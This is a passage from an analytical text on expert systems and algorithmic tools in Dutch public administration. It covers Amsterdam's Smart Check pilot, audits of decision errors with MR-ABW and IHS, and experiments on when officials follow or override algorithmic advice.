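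A software company made MR-ABW, which may have helped its adoption a good deal. A municipality that buys such a program needs somebody to keep its rules up to date for years, and a company with many customers can spread the cost among them. However, the company may have entered the market only because municipalities had become interested in applying the law more strictly. In that case, the change in attitude led to adoption partly through the supplier, and both explanations hold.

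Cost could also have counted against Tessec, and an accuracy test would not measure that. Better decisions do not always save the municipality money. If a program had shown Jonas that he was about to underpay Maria by 180 euros, paying her the correct amount would have cost the municipality 180 euros more.

Svensson's explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to distinguish it from the other explanations. It also doesn't explain why only about a fifth of municipalities used MR-ABW, since a national change of attitude affects all of them. Some of the rest may have bought another MR system, while others presumably had too few claims, a different supplier or a manager who disliked the idea. Automation could also have caused the change of attitude. Bovens and Zouridis found that automation creates pressure to standardise decisions, so officials who saw computers apply other laws strictly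 may have come to expect the same of social assistance.

The dates on which individual municipalities bought a system would be better evidence. Svensson's case would be stronger if those under the closest scrutiny bought first, even when their workloads and computers were much like their neighbours'. Purchases that followed the renewal of computer contracts would suggest that the supplier mattered more.

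### The PKO knowledge systems

Municipalities still use programs of this type. The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe their algorithms, includes an entry in its *Social Domain* pages on the PKO knowledge systems, supplied by Centric. According to the municipality of Stichtse Vecht's version of the entry, last changed in June 2024, about 80 municipalities use them for social assistance. The systems handle new applications, changes, terminations, re-examinations and the recovery of money. They turn the rules into a series of questions, reuse information the municipality already holds, and generate a decision and a report.

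The entry gives practical reasons for using the systems. They save consultants manual work, preserve knowledge within the office, simplify complicated procedures and make decisions and documents uniform. The entry also describes the output as legally correct and complete, but cites no supporting test or audit. The systems store the answers in the case software the municipality already uses, so staff do not have to enter them twice. A caseworker may care more about avoiding double entry than about a small gain in accuracy.

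According to the entry, an employee always checks the application and can depart from the proposed choices at any stage. The municipality cites this as one reason it considers the risks insignificant. It foresees no risks from the decision tree and has left the impact assessment field empty, although it classifies the algorithm as "impactful".

A register entry records what a public body says about its tool, and can be written without observing officials at work. If Jonas used PKO, the entry would be the same whether he overrode one proposal in ten or none, and whether he read every payslip or none. To judge whether the check works, a reader would need the number of overrides, the time officials spend on each claim, and the results of an independent review of a sample of files.

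Municipalities also appear to share the text of their register entries. Doesburg's entry, also under the Algorithm Register's *Social Domain*, has nearly the same summary as Stichtse Vecht's and the same figure of about 80 municipalities, but it gives August 2019 as the starting date, while Stichtse Vecht's gives January 2011. Both municipalities left the impact assessment field empty. The matching entries are therefore not independent accounts of how officials use the program.

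### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

The makers of Tessec had to persuade many municipalities to adopt their program, whereas Amsterdam built its own screening tool, tested it on live applications and then dropped it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened in Amsterdam, drawing on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the investigators several versions of the model and data on its results.

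In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application for irregularities and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay payments that people urgently need. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would give each application a risk score and eventually replace the caseworker's first selection. Investigators would still examine the applications it flagged. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with major errors. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

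The developers trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 earlier investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it relatively easy to see how each feature affects the score. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnic origin.

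The city defined fairness as wrongly investigating applicants from different groups at similar rates. This definition can conflict with others. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 40 people in each of two groups of 1,000. It also correctly flags 80 people in the first group but only 40 in the second, where fewer people made major errors. The rate of wrongful flags is the same, but two-thirds of flags are correct in the first group and only half in the second.

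Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve. Its comments led the city to use fewer features and exclude age, but in March 2022 the Participation Council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

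The first bias test, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model did not use nationality as a feature, but other features can vary with it. The team then reweighted the training data so that past cases with significant errors counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. After this change, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

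Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that an equal average could hide unequal treatment within a group. If the tool wrongly flagged 2% of migrant men and 18% of an equal number of migrant women, the average for migrants would be 10%. If the rate for everyone else were also 10%, a test by nationality alone would not reveal the disparity.

### The live pilot

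In the pilot, planned to start in March 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while a caseworker reviewed the same applications. It wanted to know whether the model was free of bias and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The model failed on both counts. It flagged more applicants than before, although its purpose was to flag fewer, and it was no better than a caseworker at choosing them. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

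| Who or what selected the applications | Applicants more likely to be flagged wrongly |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, internal test | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city said its own analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

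The training data may be one reason for the disappointing accuracy. The 3,400 cases came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applications. A model can learn to distinguish between cases that already looked suspicious and still be poor at finding suspicious cases among all applications.

The bias may have reversed because the reweighting overcorrected, because the mix of applicants had changed, or partly by chance. A pilot of this size gives only rough estimates for each group. Suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications and was wrong about 80 of them. If those 80 errors fell at random on two groups of equal size, they would split 46 to 34 or worse about one time in five, giving one group at least 35% more wrongful flags than the other.

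Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about twelve more months to test and refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found a pilot that showed enormous bias in the algorithm "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimated that the project cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

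Recent history made any sign of bias politically dangerous. The national government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud, a scandal involving algorithmic risk profiles. Rotterdam had suspended a welfare fraud model after journalists reported bias in it.

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to its caseworkers, whose selections the city's own analysis had found to be biased against Dutch nationals and women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because returning to the old procedure also meant choosing something biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. The city has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

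Chen's argument can be answered, though the answer does not excuse the delay. In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them, so the city had no reason to think that replacing one biased selection with another would help applicants. Even an official who held the tool to exactly the same standard as the caseworkers could have ended it.

### From test result to adoption

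A test predicts adoption best when it measures something the public body already wants and compares the tool with what the body would otherwise use. Amsterdam's pilot came close to this. The city had named its two criteria, ran the model beside its caseworkers on live applications, and stopped when the model met neither. Anyone relying on the earlier internal tests would have wrongly expected the model to meet both.

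Even a successful pilot might not have led to adoption. The Participation Council objected to scoring every applicant when so few commit fraud, and de Zwart questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. A lower error rate would not have answered either objection. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has since said that the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, so it is now unlikely to test even a better model.

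Testing an expert system like Tessec on sample cases is not enough to predict whether it will be adopted. Adoption also depends on who pays for the program and its updates, whether it works with the existing case software, and whether managers have to answer for departures from the statute. Adoption is equally weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that saves typing and produces tidy letters can spread to 80 municipalities even if nobody has checked whether its decisions are right.

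## Do officials make fewer legal errors with an expert system?

Expert systems apply closed norms almost without error, but Dutch files from the late 1990s contain many mistakes in the tasks that one such program left partly or wholly to officials. Groothuis found these mistakes by auditing decisions made with two programs, IHS for housing benefit and MR-ABW for social assistance. She had no matching set of decisions made without a program, so her audits show which errors remained but not how many the software prevented. Researchers at Delft University of Technology later compared people working with and without such a tool, though most participants were students.

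Groothuis used the same method in both audits. She wrote a checklist of everything the law required of a decision, drew decisions at random, and read the file behind each one. The checklist included the benefit statute, the general rules of Dutch administrative law and unwritten principles such as equal treatment. She sorted the errors into three types. Content errors concern the decision itself, such as a wrong amount. Wording errors concern the text the citizen receives, especially the reasons given for the decision. Procedural errors concern the steps an agency must take before deciding, such as verifying information.

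She also recorded how much the program helped with the task that went wrong. With full support, the program covered the whole task. With partial support, it covered part of the task and left the rest to the official. With no support, officials had only their own knowledge of the law.

### Housing benefit: 200 decisions

IHS, the planning ministry's mainframe program, processed 75% of applications without human involvement. For the other 25%, an official typed answers to on-screen questions. In every case IHS composed the letter, a machine printed it and put it in an envelope, and nobody read it before it went out.

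The ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications between July 1997 and July 1998. Groothuis drew 200 of them and found 21 errors:

| Support from IHS | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Partial | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 16 | 5 | 21 |

The absence of content errors is impressive, because the rules for calculating housing benefit were complicated. They were also all closed norms, which suit software well. But a sample of 200 cannot prove that there were none in the full set of decisions. If 1.5% of all decisions had contained a content error, about 15,000 households a year would have received one of them, and a random sample of this size would still have included none about one time in twenty.

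The amounts were also correct only if the data were. In three of the procedural errors, IHS did not check whether data were correct where Dutch law requires a check. A benefit calculated from last year's income would have passed the audit unless the file also contained this year's payslip.

The other two procedural errors were typing mistakes officials made when copying data from the application form. Neither changed the benefit. Only about a quarter of applications involved an official. If the sample followed that pattern, the two mistakes came from about 50 files rather than 200, so they are less trivial beside the other 19 errors than they look.

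All 16 wording errors were failures to give proper reasons. IHS assembled its letters from standard blocks of text, and a few of these left out steps in the reasoning, so readers could not follow how the ministry had reached its decision. An error rate of 8% across the year's 1,031,000 decisions means about 82,000 letters with inadequate reasons, or somewhere between 50,000 and 130,000 given the size of the sample. The ministry could correct all later letters of this kind by rewriting the few faulty blocks.

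### Social assistance: 30 decisions

MR-ABW had a harder job, because social assistance law contains open norms as well as calculations. A caseworker took part in every decision. The municipality that Groothuis studied made 1,145 decisions on first applications in 1999. She drew 30 and found 25 errors:

| Support from MR-ABW | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
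| Partial | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

Groothuis discussed each error with the manager of the municipality's social security department, who agreed that these cases contained errors. A single file could contain several errors, so fewer than 25 of the 30 decisions may have been faulty even though there were 25 errors. If the eight content errors were all in different files, 27% of the decisions had one. With such a small sample, the true share for that year could easily have been between 14% and 44%.

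Each of the 16 errors under partial support occurred because MR-ABW produced a text that looked finished but was missing part of the legal work, and the caseworker did not supply it.

In 11 of the 16, part of the reasons was missing. Some drafts gave only a few of the reasons for the decision, and others left important steps out of the calculation. Such a letter might tell Maria that the standard amount is 1,400 euros and that she will receive 720. She would have to guess that the municipality had subtracted 500 euros for her earnings and another 180 as a penalty. If she did not know about the penalty, she would be unlikely to tell anyone about the childcare. The caseworkers could have added the missing lines in the word processor but did not.

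The other five errors involved sanctions. Article 14(2) of the General Assistance Act listed circumstances that a municipality had to consider before it imposed a sanction. MR-ABW drafted the text imposing the sanction but did not help caseworkers weigh those circumstances. In all five cases, the caseworkers skipped this step and the sanction went ahead.

Jonas would make the same error if, without considering the childcare, he signed the draft that cuts Maria's payment. The decision would be unlawful even if considering her circumstances properly would have led to the same cut, because the law required somebody to consider them. We therefore cannot tell from the five sanction errors how many claimants lost money they should have kept.

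Groothuis concludes that users may rely too much on an expert system and fail to use their own knowledge when they need it. This is plausible. If Jonas had to write a sanction from scratch, he would have to think of a justification, which might remind him to ask why Maria gave up the job. A draft that looks complete doesn't give him that reminder. But Groothuis studied files and did not observe caseworkers at work. Some caseworkers may never have heard of Article 14(2) and would have overlooked the circumstances with or without a draft. Others may have known the rule but had no time to apply it.

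The single error under full support also cost a claimant money. Parents with a child under five could keep part of their earnings without losing the same amount in benefit. MR-ABW included all the questions needed to apply this exemption, and the claimant qualified, but the decision left it out. Groothuis found no fault in the program and thinks the caseworker probably answered one of the questions incorrectly. The claimant would have had trouble noticing the error, because a letter based on the wrong answer would not have mentioned the exemption.

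The remaining eight errors arose where MR-ABW gave no help. Five were procedural, two concerned content and one concerned wording.

### Does partial support cause errors?

In the MR-ABW table, errors are concentrated where support is partial. The IHS audit does not show this pattern, since 19 of its 21 errors arose under full support. The evidence for the pattern is therefore limited to 30 files from one municipality.

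The way Groothuis classified the errors also contributes to the pattern. Both programs produced standard texts that left out steps in the reasoning. She counted the resulting errors under full support in the IHS audit, but counted very similar errors under partial support in the MR-ABW audit, presumably because a caseworker could still edit the text. If she had also counted the 11 faulty statements of reasons from MR-ABW under full support, the totals in that table would have been 12 errors with full support, 5 with partial support and 8 with none.

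There is a case for her classification, because if a municipality gives a caseworker the task of finishing a letter, an unfinished letter is partly the caseworker's error. But the classification then describes how the office divides the work, and is little help in judging the quality of the program's text.

Groothuis did not report how many tasks fell into each category, so nobody can turn her totals into error rates. Suppose that each social assistance decision involved ten tasks with full support, four with partial support and two with none. Over 30 decisions, the error rates would be:

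| Support | Tasks | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Partial | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| None | 60 | 8 | 13% |

On these invented numbers, partial support would be no worse than no support. If each decision had involved three partly supported tasks and three unsupported ones, the error rates would be 18% with partial support and 9% with none. Differences in the number of tasks are less likely to explain the low rate under full support. It would match the rate under partial support only if the decisions had contained 16 times as many partly supported tasks as fully supported ones. That is hard to believe, because the program asks for every fact and calculates the benefit.

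Even with a complete count of tasks, some of the errors made under partial support may reflect the difficulty of the law. Developers tend to support a task only partly when it requires judgement, and officials would probably make more mistakes on such tasks even without computers.

The 16 errors are also not all independent. The five sanction errors were the same mistake, and the 11 wording errors may have come from a few defective drafts. A municipality that rarely imposed sanctions could have used the same program and had a much better result. Repeated errors are easier to fix, though, and the supplier might have removed most of these by improving a few texts and adding a screen with questions about the claimant's circumstances. A caseworker could still click through the screen without thinking, but the omission would at least be visible.

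### Errors between the program and its user

A supplier can check whether its program is correct by feeding it sample claims and comparing the results with the law. This test would have found the defective text blocks in IHS, but not the caseworker who misreported a claimant's situation, because the tester enters the facts correctly.

In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) asked how far wrong decisions can result from something other than flaws in a program's stored rules or reasoning. They reviewed the literature and identified five possible causes in the interaction between a program and its user. They then used these to look for risk factors in a Dutch municipality where staff processed claims for general income support with a knowledge-based system, a broader term that includes expert systems.

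Their case study was small, and its purpose was to illustrate how an office might use the list. A manager who knows where mistakes can arise still doesn't know how often they do. Groothuis's audits provide some numbers, although she did not sort her errors by cause in quite this way:

| How the error arose | IHS | MR-ABW |
|---|---|---|
| The program produced a faulty text or omitted a required check, with no official involved in that step | 19 | 0 |
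| An official entered something incorrectly | 2 | 1 (probably) |
| The program did part of a task and the official did not complete it | 0 | 16 |
| The official made a mistake without any support | 0 | 8 |

Of the 46 errors in the two audits, 19 involved both the program and the caseworker. These were the 17 MR-ABW errors in the two middle rows and the two typing mistakes in IHS. A supplier could have certified the stored rules as correct without preventing any of the 19.

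Only three errors came from incorrect entries, but this is probably an undercount. An auditor can recognise a wrong entry only when something else in the file contradicts it, such as a birth certificate showing that a child is four.

Finished files also don't show the mistakes that officials prevented. The audit found 11 faulty statements of reasons that caseworkers had let through, but it would have counted a draft that a caseworker had repaired as a correct decision. The program may have produced 11 bad drafts, with none repaired, or 25, with 14 repaired. An office can tell the difference only if it keeps the program's draft along with the final letter.

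### The missing comparison

Groothuis and Svensson (2000), in *Expert system support and juridical quality*, asked whether expert systems improve decisions and whether they guarantee that clients receive correct treatment. The MR-ABW audit, which first appeared in that paper, shows that there is no such guarantee, because a municipality can use an expert system every day and still make unlawful decisions.

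Groothuis's results don't show whether MR-ABW reduced content errors, because we don't know how many the same caseworkers would have made without it. They made eight in those 30 files with the program. If they would have made 12 without it, the program prevented four, but if they would have made only five, it added three.

In the two audits, Groothuis found about one error for every ten IHS decisions and more than eight for every ten MR-ABW decisions. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of the programs, because social assistance was the harder job. It seems to support the suggestion by Bovens and Zouridis that offices do worst when officials rely on a program that covers only part of the task, but Article 14(2) could not have been reduced to a calculation even with full automation.

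A better study would have used the same checklist on files from municipalities without an expert system, or on the same municipality's files from before it bought one. It would also have needed many more files. If caseworkers made content errors in 40% of decisions without a program and 27% with one, a researcher would have to read about 190 files from each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Checking 380 files against a long legal checklist is a lot of work, but it would cost little compared with installing such programs across a country.

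Laboratory studies are easier to arrange. Svensson mentions favourable studies of Tessec, a system similar to MR-ABW. These make it likely that MR-ABW helped with some tasks, but they do not show what happened once caseworkers were used to printing the draft.

### The Delft experiment

In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) compared how people decided immigration cases without a decision tool, with an expert system and with a machine learning model. They based the cases on asylum requests and residence permit applications to the Dutch immigration service, which has used an automated decision system since 2010. They chose only cases whose outcome nobody disputed, so that each had a correct answer.

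Participants received the relevant law and 30 cases in random order, and had to grant or refuse each application. The expert system, which the paper calls "business rules", proposed a decision and let participants inspect the rules and data behind it. The machine learning model also proposed a decision, with a level of certainty but no explanation.

Half of each tool's suggestions were wrong. Some mistakes arose naturally. The researchers had put exceptions and ambiguous descriptions into the cases, and the expert system had no rules for some of them. The machine learning model had learned partly from incorrect data and missed subtle differences between cases. The researchers created further mistakes by giving the tools wrong facts or by including rules that did not fit the situation. They did not tell participants how often the tools would be right, and gave no feedback during the session.

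The average numbers of correct decisions out of 30 were:

| Participants | No tool | Machine learning | Expert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants made an average of 6.8 mistakes working alone, 5.35 with machine learning and 4.2 with the expert system, which is 38% fewer than alone. Their scores were also less spread out when they had a tool. The variance fell from 15.69 without one to 9.04 with machine learning and 8.30 with the expert system. Most of this change came from inexperienced participants, whose scores had differed most when they worked alone.

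Both tools helped, which is surprising because their suggestions were right only half the time, no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. Anyone who followed every suggestion would have scored 15, far below the 23.2 that people scored alone. The benefit must have come from something other than the quality of the advice. The expert system displayed its rules and data, which may have served as a checklist for the case. With either tool, participants may have looked again when a suggestion seemed wrong. The model's certainty figures may also have helped, if they were lower for its wrong suggestions.

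The scores also imply that participants rejected most of the wrong suggestions. The expert system gave 15 wrong suggestions in 30 cases, and participants made 4.2 mistakes on average. They therefore rejected at least 72% of the wrong suggestions, even if every mistake came from following one. For machine learning, the minimum is 64%. Janssen and colleagues report only total scores, so the exact rates are unknown.

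These rates might be lower in an office with a good tool. Some of the mistakes in the experiment were obvious, and a participant who spotted two or three had good reason to examine the next suggestion carefully. A caseworker whose tool has been right 200 times in a row has much less reason to do so.

Participants who had the tool made fewer mistakes than those who had none, although experienced participants failed to catch some wrong suggestions. The experiment is better evidence that explanations and a second look can help than that people follow algorithms blindly, which is the danger the paper's title emphasises.

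### Students, visas and statistics

The participants were mostly master's students on programmes that prepare people for government work, because Janssen and colleagues could not recruit enough decision-makers at the immigration service. A few civil servants from another large agency also took part. Their results seemed similar to the students', but there were too few of them for a statistical test.

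Participants counted as experienced if they had applied for a visa or residence permit, so the researchers put international students in this group. The experienced group averaged 3.3 more correct decisions than the inexperienced group, a larger difference than the 2.6 gained from the expert system. This suggests that knowledge of the subject matters, but it does not show that long service in an immigration office has the same effect, because applying for a permit is different from deciding applications.

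The F values that Janssen and colleagues report are also much higher than the usual calculation would give. They used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with a measure of background variation. A large F value suggests that the differences are not due to chance. The reported values are 421 for experience and 86 for the type of support. They are so high because the calculation uses an unusually small measure of background variation, which is how far the effect of support differed between experienced and inexperienced people. With the more usual measure, the variation among people in the same group, the published figures give about 60 and 12. Both would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

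The advantage of the expert system over machine learning is less certain. The averages differ by 1.15 correct decisions. Given the published variation within groups, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two tools were equally helpful, and comparing three pairs of conditions gives more chances for such a difference to appear. The calculation also assumes that all 180 scores came from different people, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did or whether 60 people each worked under all three conditions.

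Janssen and colleagues advise public bodies that use expert systems to be reluctant to replace them with machine learning. This is sensible for decisions governed by written rules, if only because an official can check the program's rules against the statute. But the experiment supports the advice only modestly, because the researchers trained the model partly on faulty data and gave participants no explanation of its suggestions. A model that was trained on better data and explained its suggestions might have done as well as the expert system.

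The Delft experiment also left out much of what Groothuis examined. Participants did not write reasons, verify data or ask an applicant for more information, and some were annoyed that they could only grant or refuse. In the MR-ABW audit, 17 of the 25 errors concerned wording or procedure, and the experiment's score would not have counted any of those 17.

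## When do officials follow a tool's advice, and when do they set it aside?

In survey experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants, around nine in ten participants set a score aside when a written assessment contradicted it. Clerks in Polish job centres overrode a computer's proposal in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The figures are not directly comparable, because every experimental case included a contradiction, while many of the Polish proposals may have been unremarkable. But the participants also had nothing to lose by disagreeing, whereas the clerks were short of time and worried about their supervisors.

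### A score for three teachers

The Delft participants rejected most of the wrong suggestions they saw, but nobody tested whether they would have treated the same suggestions differently if a person had made them. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) made that comparison in three experiments. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers said that the score had proved 95% accurate. They told a randomly chosen group of participants that an algorithm had produced it, and the rest that consultants had.

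The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 had the best or the middling written assessment, never the worst. Participants who dismissed her were therefore following the score, while those who dismissed the teacher with the worst assessment were following the personnel officer. If people defer to computers in particular, more of them should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when the score comes from an algorithm.

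| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens are relevant here because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. Neither study of citizens found a difference larger than chance could explain. With both groups combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants. The margin of error allows for a true figure of about 15% for the algorithm, so the experiments may have missed a small preference for algorithms among citizens.

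The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than identical advice from the consultants, a pattern called algorithm aversion. It affected about four decisions in a hundred.

### Do the experiments rule out automation bias?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, but they measured it as extra deference to an algorithm compared with a human expert. That measure would miss someone who accepts a computer's output against the evidence because they trust every official-looking number, whoever produced it. Such a person would follow the algorithm and the human expert equally often.

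Few participants followed the score at all, which is better evidence against widespread deference. Some of those who did may have chosen carelessly. In the first study, almost as many participants given an algorithmic score (11.2%) dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst assessment.

It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake. The payslip on Jonas's desk proves that the amount he approved is wrong, but the personnel officer's opinion did not prove that the score was wrong. A participant who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a good reason to dismiss the teacher with the 4. If the claim had been true, most participants would have ignored the better source.

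Each participant also made only one decision, with a tool they had never used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that automation bias is well documented in aviation and health care, where people use reliable systems every day. They warn that officials could become more deferential as they get used to tools that perform well.

### A teacher called El Amrani

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed El Amrani, while 8.6% dismissed a teacher with the same score and a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people are more willing to follow advice that matches a stereotype.

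The evidence for this is fairly weak. The percentages represent 47 people and 35 people. The difference passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the test looks solely for an effect in the expected direction, which is what the researchers had said in advance they would do. The results also differed by source:

| Source of the score | Dismissed El Amrani | Dismissed the teacher with a Dutch name |
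|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Consultants | 12.9% | 6.2% |

Nearly all of the gap came from participants advised by consultants. The contrast with algorithmic advice could be due to chance, so it does not show that algorithms reduce the problem. But the study's evidence of selective adherence to algorithms is a difference of only one percentage point.

El Amrani also had the lowest score in every version in which she appeared. Some participants may have wanted to dismiss her because of her name and would have done so even if she had scored 8. That would be ordinary discrimination, which the advice neither caused nor excused. A version in which she had a high score would have helped to distinguish this from selective adherence. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports selective adherence, including research cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc which found that Kentucky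 judges were more likely to override low risk scores for black defendants than for white ones.

### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% dismissed El Amrani and 8.3% dismissed the teacher with a Dutch name. They answered the survey between 2 and 22 February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to select claims for its staff to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found both the selection and the staff's investigations discriminatory.

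Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, not a significant difference. This result fits the explanation, although a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. The comparison also covers only the source of the advice, so it doesn't explain why participants were more lenient with El Amrani.

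The researchers consider two other explanations. Participants may have given the answer that looked good, especially since the panel that invited them had links to the government. Or civil servants may be less prejudiced than other citizens because of their training. The researchers doubt the second explanation because other studies have found discrimination among professional officials. Training alone should also lead to equal treatment, but these civil servants favoured El Amrani.

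Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, the study cannot show whether the difference between officials and citizens is lasting or a reaction to a few weeks of news. It gives little reason to expect the same result from officials today.

### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied a belief that officials acquire through their work. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officers chose between two locations from which to help close off the area. A mock system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended a location.

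The researchers had interviewed other officers beforehand to learn which location police would normally favour. For the robbery, those officers favoured the location near the highway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars. The system recommended the favoured location to some officers and the other location to the rest. Some officers also received a short explanation, for example that robbers often flee by highway.

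The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Their average rating was about 5.3 when the recommendation matched professional judgement. When it did not, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The effect of agreement was unlikely to be due to chance, while the effect of explanations was too small to distinguish from zero.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow recommendations that confirm what they already think. This slightly overstates the result on trust, because officers' trust was above the middle of the scale even for recommendations that went against their views. The evidence on following is indirect. Agreement raised trust by about 0.4 points, and each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. Through trust alone, an officer who would otherwise follow the system half the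 time would follow it about 52% of the time.

Agreement could still have a much larger effect on decisions, because officers who already prefer the highway will go there whatever the system recommends, in which case the advice has not influenced them. To measure its influence, researchers need to know where officers go without it. The experiment included a group that received no advice, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not help to test their hypotheses.

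Trusting a tool that agrees with you is often reasonable. If experienced officers usually know where robbers go, a system that keeps sending them elsewhere is probably worse than one that agrees with them. But officers may miss the tool's mistakes when they make the same ones themselves, and these may include prejudices that the tool has learned from old police data.

The police study's result for explanations is compatible with the Delft experiment, in which participants who could inspect an expert system's rules did best, because the police study measured trust while Delft measured correct answers. A useful explanation should lower trust in a bad recommendation and raise it in a good one, so average trust may not change. In a later chapter, *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue that an explanation should help an officer decide whether to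 follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. They think its success depends partly on the person, the task and the organisation.

### What children's services staff told Snow

Survey experiments leave out colleagues, deadlines and months of experience with the same tool. Thea Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in British and American children's services about three tools. One, a British dashboard, flagged children who met fixed criteria, such as poor school attendance. Another gave an American county's intake team a risk score. The third gave British staff a two-page summary of a family's history and risks.

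Nine of the 13 people combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two of them showed more than one pattern. A practitioner on the American team said that if a case the team had meant to close scored 20, they would look at it again. They might not change the decision, but they would check that it still seemed right.

Snow found five conditions that were common among the people who combined the tool with their own judgement:

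- they understood which data the tool used and roughly how it worked;
- they accepted that human judgement has limits and biases;
- they could see what the tool added to their work;
- they had a chance to suggest changes to it;
- its output mostly matched their experience and expectations.

People who ignored the tool tended to be in the opposite position. The data in the British dashboard, for example, were often out of date. One practitioner complained repeatedly, but nothing changed, and she stopped relying on the dashboard. She had once visited a school about a child flagged as high-risk and learned that the child had died. A colleague who was invited to help improve the data kept using the dashboard and asked partner organisations for fresh information before each meeting.

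The conditions are plausible, but they come from a small number of interviews, and some may partly result from using a tool rather than lead to its use. Someone who ignores a tool, for example, has little reason to learn how it works. The fifth condition also may not be desirable. Snow regards it as a form of confirmation bias, and it resembles what Selten and colleagues found among police officers.

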